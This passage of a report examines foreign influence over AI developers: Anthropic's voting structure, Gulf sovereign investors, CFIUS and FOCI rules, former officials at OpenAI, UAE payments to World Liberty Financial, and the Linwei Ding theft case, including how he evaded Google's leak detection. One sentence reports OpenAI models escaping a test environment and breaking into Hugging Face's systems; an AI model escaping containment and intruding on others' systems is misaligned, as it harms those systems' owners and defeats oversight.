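| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
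| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

A fund with a tenth of all Class A shares would have about 5 percent of the general vote. Even if it bought every Class A share on the market, it would have 49.9 percent, and the founders' single Class F share would still outvote it. The seven founders choose by majority how to cast that share, so any four can decide a general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes.

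The trust adds a second barrier because it elects four of the seven directors, and Class A and Class F shares have no vote in those elections. An investor who won over the founders could therefore still face a board mostly chosen by the trust. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

These barriers have limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' extra votes will also disappear once most founders have left. At that point, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows takeovers because an outsider can replace only some of the directors each year. Class A shares would then count for much more in electing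 the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A state fund that can wait for decades might find this worthwhile, though the trust would still choose a majority of the directors.

This structure also means that a foreign government would gain more influence by persuading four founders, or a majority of the trust's five planned trustees, than by buying any number of shares on the open market.

Anthropic has disclosed only two large shareholders, and neither is a foreign state. Amazon holds about 14.7 percent and Google's parent Alphabet about 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Both hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes. Anthropic did not have to name holders below 5 percent unless they were selling in the offering, so foreign states could still own a large combined stake through smaller holdings. Six companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately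 alongside the listing, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, in which Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent.

Large investment managers generally have to report their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter, and Mubadala and QIA have both done so for other companies. The first reports that could include Anthropic are due in February 2027.

### The hope of future money

Amodei's worry about soft power is easier to test now that Anthropic publishes its accounts. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The listing and the private sale added about $105 billion. The total is more than three times the $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within a year, so the company could pay those without another investor.

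Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and much of that money has to come from future revenue or new investors. For now the company can sell shares to anyone, and demand at its listing was strong enough for it to increase both the price and the size of the offering. But if AI companies later fell out of favour with stock market investors, a foreign state fund with tens of billions of dollars to spend could become very important to Anthropic again.

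A large shareholder could also threaten to sell. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX's board discussed cashing in some of its holdings in October, without specifying which ones. But Anthropic shareholders with stakes above 0.5 percent have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year. After that, a sudden sale could lower the share price and hurt employees whose pay depends on it, though it would also reduce the value of MGX's own stake.

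On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's balance sheet makes that promise more believable than it would have been in July 2025. OpenAI and SpaceX have their own finances and Gulf shareholders, so we can infer little about their positions from Anthropic's.

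### Data centres and chips

A government that hosts a data centre has powers over it that a shareholder lacks. It controls the electricity supply, issues the staff's visas and can send police into the building. If a developer stores model weights there, the host's intelligence service may also have a better chance of stealing them.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would help build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. That November, xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain. These projects give the Gulf states more practical leverage than their shares do, because a developer that has moved customers onto a cluster can't quickly move them off it. The amount of leverage depends on what the cluster is used for. Losing a site that serves users would be expensive, but the company could send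 the traffic elsewhere, whereas it could lose months if it were training its next model there.

The state investors are also becoming suppliers outside the Gulf. MGX and its partners bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX is developing a campus with the AI company Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. According to Chong's *'IPO and beyond'*, GIC says it has helped Anthropic with its infrastructure needs through a business called Theseus and introduced its managers to business leaders around the world. This is not sinister, and most companies would welcome it. But a company can replace a shareholder's cash more easily than its data centre, so it makes sense to look at what a sovereign investor supplies as well as what it owns.

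The Gulf projects' need for advanced Nvidia chips mostly gives leverage to Washington, which decides whether to license their export. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or the equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, and it can approve fewer next time. American officials have worried that technology sent to the UAE could reach China. G42 gave up its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A Gulf government caught pressing an American developer for secrets would risk losing the chips, and that risk probably restrains it more than any shareholder contract.

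Washington's power to restrain foreign state investors matters only if it is willing to use it. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and its state-backed investment firm MGX paid for a $2 billion deal in 2025 with a digital currency from the Trump family's company. An administration that wants the investment has a reason to overlook a minor abuse, though none of this proves that it has done so.

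### What MGX learns about three rivals

The contracts for the Gulf funds' private investments are not public. Amodei's phrase "purely financial" suggests that Anthropic offered neither board seats nor technical briefings, but it describes what he was looking for in 2025, and the terms he signed in 2026 may differ.

At the October meeting, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic, a week before Anthropic's prospectus became public. They could have learned this from news reports or ordinary accounts for investors. Sheikh Tahnoon attended the meeting, along with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Peng Xiao, who runs G42. Anything that American developers tell MGX in confidence could therefore reach both a security official and the head of an AI company, unless a contract prevents MGX from sharing it with its own board.

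Anthropic's listing reduces this problem, because MGX should now mostly learn about the company's results when everyone else does. OpenAI is still private.

MGX also owns parts of companies that compete with one another, which can raise antitrust concerns in the United States. Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 restricts a person or company from having directors on the boards of two competitors. The Chinese technology company Tencent owned the game developer Riot Games and had appointed two directors to the board of Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Both directors resigned in December 2024 after the US Justice Department raised concerns under section 8, and Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors or observers at Epic.

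CFIUS did not take this action, and section 8 would have applied equally to an American investor. Tencent kept its Epic shares. The same law would make it difficult for MGX to have directors at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but wouldn't stop it from owning large stakes in both or receiving their financial accounts. It is less certain whether the law covers board observers.

### Money behind a venture fund

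A company's list of shareholders may not show whose money the company has taken. A venture capital fund has a general partner, which chooses the investments, and limited partners, which supply most of the money and usually stay out of the decisions. The company's records show the fund, but the names of the limited partners are normally confidential.

According to Forbes, DAMAC holds about a quarter of its Anthropic stake through a fund run by Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Californian firm. DAMAC is a private company and has talked openly about the investment, but a state could use the same arrangement without disclosing it. MGX has outside investors of its own, so even a stake described as Emirati may partly belong to others.

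ProPublica reported in 2025 on court testimony that SpaceX accepted Chinese investors if their money came through the Cayman Islands or another offshore centre. The testimony came from an investor close to the company and concerned SpaceX before it owned xAI. It does not show that any of the money came from the Chinese state.

A foreign government that invests in a fund as a hidden limited partner usually has very little power. It can't vote the fund's shares, and the developer can hardly do favours for an investor it doesn't know about. The bigger danger is a general partner who knows about the investment, wants money from the same government for the next fund, and sits on the developer's board. That director could pass on information, or argue for a decision without the other directors realising that it would please the government.

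### What CFIUS and FOCI cover

CFIUS can impose conditions on the foreign investments it reviews, and the president can block a deal or order an investor to sell.

CFIUS does not treat a passive investor as gaining control if it holds 10 percent or less of a company's votes. To count as passive, the investor must have no plan to direct the company and no rights that would let it do so. A "purely financial" stake in Anthropic, with a few percent of Class A shares and no special access, would qualify for this exemption, even though a national security adviser chairs the investor.

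Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. A state-backed investor must file if it acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the investor. This rule was plainly not designed for trillion-dollar companies. At the May valuation, a quarter of Anthropic would have cost $241 billion, and under its present share structure, 25 percent of the votes would require about half of all the Class A shares. Another rule requires filings for some much smaller investments in critical technologies, but only if exporting the technology to the investor would require a licence. The government has not consistently treated AI models as controlled exports, so it's hard to say how often that rule applies to their developers.

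The rules are looser for foreign investments made through a fund. A foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory committee without making the investment subject to review, as long as an American general partner manages the fund and the limited partner has no control over the fund's decisions and no access to important technical information. If nobody reports an investment to CFIUS, CFIUS has to find it on its own. It also keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders generally can't tell whether it ever examined MGX's stakes.

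The test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) protects classified work. A company that wants a facility clearance must tell the Pentagon about foreign holders of 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, foreign directors, debts to foreign lenders and income from abroad. Officials ask whether a foreign interest could direct the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified contracts, even if it has never tried to. The questions about debt and income make the FOCI test better than a CFIUS review at finding dependence on foreign money that doesn't involve shares.

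If officials find a problem with a foreign holder, the remedy depends on how much power the holder has. If it is too small to elect a director, a board resolution that excludes it from classified matters may be enough. If it is a majority owner, the Pentagon may require that American citizens with security clearances vote its shares. Anthropic has a Top Secret clearance, so it has to report significant changes in its foreign ownership, but a stake the size of MGX's would probably fall below the 5 percent reporting threshold.

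FOCI rules do little to protect a developer's ordinary business. The Pentagon could be satisfied that a foreign shareholder has no access to classified files, even as that shareholder learns a great deal about the developer's next commercial model, which may matter more to a rival state. Neither system covers an investor that has no special rights but lets the company know it might invest again next year.

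## Former officials on company payrolls and officials with money in AI

CFIUS and FOCI reviews deal mostly with investments, debts and contracts, but people can also connect a government to an AI company. Developers hire former officials who know how agencies work, and some serving officials, or their families, have money in businesses that government decisions affect.

A company's tie to a current or former official may bring it only expertise, as when a retired general helps protect its computers. The tie may also bring access, so that the company gets a hearing or information that its competitors don't. The most serious possibility is capture, in which someone who is supposed to decide for the public, or for a company, decides for somebody else's benefit. The same appointment can look identical from outside in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whom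 the person met, what they argued for, and whether the decision differed from the one a comparable company or country got without the tie.

### Paul Nakasone at OpenAI

General Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying for the United States, and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, until he retired in February 2024. He joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI (2024) announced that he would also join the board's Safety and Security Committee, and stressed the need to protect its training computers, model weights and customer data.

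At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). By the following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee now belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Nakasone is one member of the committee and has no individual veto.

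He knows how state hackers work because he commanded some as NSA director. His contacts may have become more valuable since he joined, because the June 2026 executive order lets the current NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*). He saw only one possible reason for putting an NSA director on the board. The obvious fear is that OpenAI would help the agency spy on its users, who tell ChatGPT a great deal about themselves, though Snowden offered no evidence of such a plan. American agencies can already demand data from a company through the courts, so a friendly director would matter more for requests that the company is free to refuse.

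Little is public about what the committee has done. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had delayed other models. He said nobody had objected. The testimony appears in a September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public. The testimony shows that the committee has real power, but not which side Nakasone took or whether he changed anyone's mind.

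The campaign also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Nakasone's background probably mattered most for that decision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Computer security is Nakasone's field, but it also isn't known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no sign that they have dedicated staff.

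The best public evidence of Nakasone's independence from the government comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that on 2 March 2026, days after OpenAI took a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had refused, he told a conference that Anthropic was "not a supply chain risk" and that the government needed both companies. He was criticising the administration and defending a competitor, which suggests that he does not simply represent the government at OpenAI. In the same talk, though, two years after retiring, he asked the public to trust "us being the National Security Agency, our intelligence community". Identifying with the agency in this way could influence how a director judges a surveillance contract, even if nobody gives him instructions.

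There is good evidence of expertise, a plausible case for access and no documented case of capture. The committee's minutes and a record of when Nakasone recused himself would help clarify this. Inside Philanthropy still listed him on both the board and the committee in 2026.

### Who else has moved, and under what conditions

Several other former officials now work for developers:

- Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, was Anthropic's head of national security by July 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025).
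- Joseph Larson oversaw Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known military AI programme, and now leads OpenAI's dealings with government (ExecutiveBiz's *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board*).
- Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, announced in June 2026 that he would lead an OpenAI team working on policy and the company's internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)).
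- Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, became OpenAI's senior counsellor for national security modernisation in November 2026 (Reuters' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026)).

Driscoll left the Pentagon in September after months of tension with Hegseth, but he went to law school with Vice President JD Vance, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026). His job at OpenAI includes working with government officials. American law generally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, and permanently bars any former official from representing someone else in a specific contract or case that they handled personally. It restricts advice given inside the company much less, so Driscoll could explain to OpenAI's staff how the Army buys software even while he couldn't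 ask the Army to buy it.

Britain has published its conditions on former officials' jobs case by case. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister whose government founded the AI institute that tests Anthropic's models, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, while still a member of Parliament. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic and a matching letter on Microsoft, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), then the watchdog for such jobs, considered his decisions in office and the information and influence he could offer. ACOBA told him not to lobby the government or members of Parliament for either company for two years, PYMNTS reported.

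British rules usually count the two years from a minister's last day in office. Sunak's was in July 2024, so his ban has probably expired. ACOBA could only advise, and it closed on 12 October 2025, three days after it published the Sunak letters, as the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* confirms.

Paul Christiano still works for the government, as a senior technical adviser at its model-testing office, CAISI. He has also joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation says that at CAISI he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

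A good argument for appointing Christiano is that he may be harder to reassure than a typical director, since he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The appointment also appears to meet a condition of the 2025 restructuring. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the foundation must have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and in September Kolter was the only one.

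Recusal stops Christiano from helping CAISI judge his own company or its competitors. But he may already know things about OpenAI's rivals that no other OpenAI director does, because he has worked on evaluating frontier models for the government. His duty to keep the government's secrets is then the main protection for Anthropic and Google.

### David Sacks and the ethics waivers

American officials who have money in AI face a stricter rule than former officials do. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a government matter that would affect their own finances. They can sell the investment, stay out of the matter, or ask for a waiver. The person who appointed them may grant the waiver after deciding that the investment is not substantial enough to affect their work.

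The rule also covers special government employees, outsiders who can keep their private jobs while serving the government for up to 130 days a year. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was one of them when he served as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He took no pay and remained with his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

Weiss (2025) reported from a government ethics memo that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. Sacks also gave up investments in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025).

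He received two waivers in March 2025. The one for cryptocurrency, dated 5 March, covered "particular matters of general applicability", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. In ethics law, this phrase means decisions about a whole industry, such as a new regulation. The waiver would not cover a contract or prosecution involving one company in which he had invested. Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier.

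The waivers said that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. That can be true of someone with 400 investments, because the number of holdings doesn't show how much they are worth. But outsiders couldn't check the claim because his financial disclosure form was not public, as senators complained in a Senate Banking Committee letter. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis.

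*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation of Sacks, went further. His spokeswoman said that the claim of a conflict of interest was false, that he had followed the rules, and that the job had cost him money.

Both sides could be partly right. If Sacks pushed for lighter regulation of AI, hundreds of his companies might gain, but he had argued for similar policies before he took office, and Trump presumably chose him partly for that reason. An adviser may profit from advice he has always given without having been corrupted. Showing capture would take more than a list of investments, such as a policy he changed in a way that suited one of his holdings, or a decision that helped a Craft company and left out its direct competitors.

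In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) announced an inquiry into whether he had passed the 130-day limit for special government employees. He would have reached it in late July if he had worked every weekday from the inauguration, but the count depends on which days he actually worked. He later said he was no longer a special government employee, according to AI Directory.

He seems to have kept his influence after leaving the post, since his concerns reportedly led Trump to reject the May 2026 draft of the executive order on AI. Waivers and limits on days worked do little to restrain a former adviser who still talks to the president.

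### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Section 208 does not apply to the president, whose family received the largest reported payment from people tied to a foreign state to relatives of a serving American official.

Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's special envoy, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, the Abu Dhabi investment vehicle Aryam Investment 1 agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the company. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and MGX's chairman, backed the purchase. He also chairs G42, which wanted American chips. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, the Trump family's entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs' at least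 $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake only a year later, but World Liberty had publicly announced its deal with MGX in May 2025. MGX would use the company's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to be worth exactly one dollar, and its issuer takes in dollars, invests them and keeps the interest for as long as the tokens stay in circulation. At a yield of 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and the Senate Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

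The main dates are these:

| Date | Emirati money | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | |
| 31 March 2025 | | CFIUS clears G42's investment in Cerebras, an American AI chip company |
| Early May 2025 | MGX chooses USD1 for its $2 billion Binance deal | |
| 13 May 2025 | | Commerce Department withdraws a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports to the UAE and many other countries |
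| 14 May 2025 | | Preliminary deal for the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commerce Department authorises up to 35,000 Nvidia chips for G42 |

The White House and World Liberty deny any connection between the deal and chip policy. World Liberty called the claim "100% false", and a White House spokeswoman said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that "There are no conflicts of interest", according to Fortune (2026). The White House counsel, David Warrington, told ABC News that the president takes no part in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities (*White House faces questions over UAE royal’s investment*). Trump's son Eric signed the agreement. Trump said that he had not known about the investment and that his sons were handling the business, according to The Block's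 *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*.

People close to the UAE government invested heavily in the president's family business, and his administration then made decisions worth a great deal to a company those people ran. That is a conflict of interest, whatever anyone intended. The trust doesn't remove it, because Trump can still profit. His disclosure for 2025 showed more than $1.4 billion in income from the family's crypto ventures, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

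This doesn't prove that the money caused the decisions. The administration had other reasons to allow chip sales to the UAE, including the country's promised investment in the United States, and Nvidia was lobbying for wider exports. The Commerce Department also approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain, and no similar Saudi stake in World Liberty is publicly known. This comparison is the best evidence against a direct exchange of money for chips, but it isn't conclusive, because Washington may have wanted to treat two rival neighbours alike. The November approval also gave G42 only about a third of the chips it might have expected each year under the May deal.

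The Senate Democrats count ten decisions that favoured the UAE, including the chip approvals, a faster CFIUS process for trusted foreign investors and Trump's pardon of Binance's founder. Their list includes only favourable decisions, so it can't show how often the administration refused the UAE. IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) rightly presents their report as an accusation.

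If Trump didn't know about Aryam's stake, it could not have swayed him in May 2025. But he could have known about the Binance deal, because it was public before the chip agreement. The payments might also have created goodwill without anyone mentioning chips, in which case no incriminating document would exist.

Internal records could still help show whether the money influenced the export decision. The money would look much less important if career staff at the Commerce Department recommended the exports on the same terms before January 2025, and much more important if they objected and someone at the White House overruled them soon after a payment. Witkoff's role would also matter because, unlike the president, he is subject to section 208. World Liberty says only that he had no part in Aryam's purchase, so it is unclear whether he worked on the chip exports.

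On 22 October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in the stablecoin company Circle, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He argues that both Emirati deals violated the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which forbids federal officeholders to accept payments or gifts from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it did not authorise the suit. On 25 November James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that subpoenas and sworn testimony could reveal more about the Aryam agreement. Democrats will be able to issue those subpoenas when they take control of Congress in January.

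## Spies and insider theft

Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board was public, and reporters eventually found the Emirati stake in World Liberty. A foreign state can also work through a person who hides the connection from the start. Companies call this an insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages.

Most of what the public knows about spying and insider theft at AI companies comes from two cases. In the first, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied the company's AI secrets while building a career in China. The second, newer case is an allegation, based mostly on accounts from unnamed officials, that Chinese intelligence recruited a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive.

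### How a state reaches an insider

A state can acquire knowledge without sending a trained spy by paying people to bring it home, leaving them to decide whether to take what belongs to others. Chinese talent programmes offer researchers abroad salaries, research money, lab space and other rewards for passing on what they know, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. Most countries compete for scientists, and accepting such an offer is not a crime in itself, but problems arise when the knowledge belongs to an employer.

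Start-up funding can work in much the same way. An engineer who wants to found a company has to convince investors that he can build something difficult, and the easiest way is to show them something his employer has already built. Investors don't need to ask him to steal it. If the state has made clear which technologies it wants, it may benefit from the theft without ever knowing about it.

Gathering information through personal relationships takes more patience. An intelligence service can have someone befriend an executive or do business with him and then collect what he says in ordinary conversation, and the executive may never learn that he was a source.

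A government can use threats to recruit insiders who would not steal for money. An engineer in California may have parents in a country whose government can take away their jobs, passports or freedom, which gives the engineer a strong reason to hide the pressure from the company. Prosecutors said Ding wanted money and a bigger career, and did not allege that he was coerced.

The United States also spies on foreign companies. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September 2026 that the agency was expanding its espionage against Chinese companies in fields such as AI and chips, according to *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage* (Ma, 2026). The Washington Post reported a Pentagon plan to use spies posing as business executives, which the Pentagon denied.

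### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to see much of what he later took. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. They include the designs of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and of its systems built around another supplier's graphics chips, as well as a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

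The files all concerned infrastructure. The categories don't include the weights of Gemini or any other model, so nobody could have used the files to run a Google model right away. But the files might have stayed useful for longer than weights would, because a good method for linking thousands of chips helps with every model a company trains afterwards.

How useful the documents were is disputed. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, testified that replicating even part of the system from the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets was very implausible. Some evidence from China supports his view. The Wire China reports from the trial that when Ding and a business partner pitched their plans to the investment firm Sinovation Ventures in 2023, it turned them down partly because they hadn't explained the implementation in enough depth.

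Published counts of the files vary. The first charges, described in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, cited more than 500 files, and the 2025 indictment cited more than 1,000. Prosecutors eventually put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only about 2,400 of those pages contained the alleged trade secrets.

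### From a recruiter's message to a start-up

In August 2020 Ding began writing to a recruiter in China, Julian Li, on the messaging app WeChat. Li later put him in touch with six companies, without much success. One thought he had too little experience with graphics chips.

In April 2022 Li passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. Ding spoke to Yuan in May, and on 21 May he first uploaded Google files to a personal account. In June Rongshu offered to make Ding chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares.

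That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Ding still worked at Google and already had the documents, so this reasoning did not cover him. Many engineers think about changing employers in roughly the same way, and they have a point, since nobody can unlearn their work.

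Ding parted from Rongshu in spring 2023, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a well-known Chinese programme that funds start-ups. Prosecutors said his demonstration video showed Google's technology. They also said he created a fake email account for a Google vice president, used it to agree to give himself a reference, and downloaded a voice changer the day before the reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place. If prosecutors are right, MiraclePlus was partly a victim of Ding's lies, which would be odd for an organisation that supposedly draws secrets out of American companies.

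### How he avoided notice, and what exposed him

Google had software to catch people sending confidential files out of the company. It looked for clues such as the author's name or the folder a document came from. Ding removed these clues by copying text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDFs, which he then uploaded. The volume of activity also made his uploads harder to spot. A Google security witness said the upload-tracking software alone recorded six million events a day.

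Google also had a system that was supposed to raise an alarm when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places. In December 2023, Ding had an intern scan his badge in California on three days while he was in China looking for investors. Google did not notice the mismatch. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google required people to return to the office.

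Google did notice when Ding uploaded another batch of files from China on 2 December. Some contained information about employees, so the company suspected that he might be planning to poach colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him in China on 8 December. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Fuller closed the case, although more than 14,000 pages were still in Ding's account.

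Ding resigned on 26 December, when he had already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. A couple of days later, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation he had given at a MiraclePlus investor day in November, where his slides advertised his work on Google's computing platform. Google suspended his access within about an hour, and its investigators then searched his history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

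The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft. The company caught only the last batch by itself, and it accepted a signed promise as the remedy. It missed the main thefts for more than a year and a half and found them only because Ding had boasted in public. A quieter thief, or one who already worked for an intelligence service and did not need investors, might have escaped detection.

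### Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage

The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation. Seven were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which also requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

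In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The timing of the evidence was decisive. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from the following autumn. He had then listed state-owned companies as prospective customers and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying he would help China reach the international level in computing power. Chhabria thought this showed at most that Ding had by then "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", and could not show what he had intended months earlier. He also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government.

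As a fallback, prosecutors pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. He had applied to the talent programme by then, so a theft at that point would have fitted the evidence of intent much better. But Chhabria said prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

The acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove what Ding intended. It doesn't rule out that the Chinese state gained from the files, though prosecutors had no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone. From the public record, he looks like an ambitious engineer who stole first and looked for government customers later. A talent programme is very unlikely to have recruited him for the thefts, because he had finished them before he applied, though he may well have known such programmes existed.

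On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

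On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law against trade-secret theft and found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from such theft. That finding doesn't depend on a link to the Chinese government. Beijing objected and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

MiraclePlus says it never invested in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both could be true if the affiliate had not provided the capital before Ding's arrest.

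### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers depend on, and Washington restricts sales of the best ones to China. In late October 2026, Swan, Haberman and colleagues reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but is not related to him. The sources were people briefed on classified surveillance who spoke anonymously.

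In a second report, *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, Barnes, Mickle and colleagues wrote that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather intelligence on Jensen Huang. The ministry wanted to learn about American AI chips and perhaps influence Nvidia to push for selling its most advanced chips to China. Officials also worried that Huang, who often talks to President Trump, could reveal what the president was thinking about export controls.

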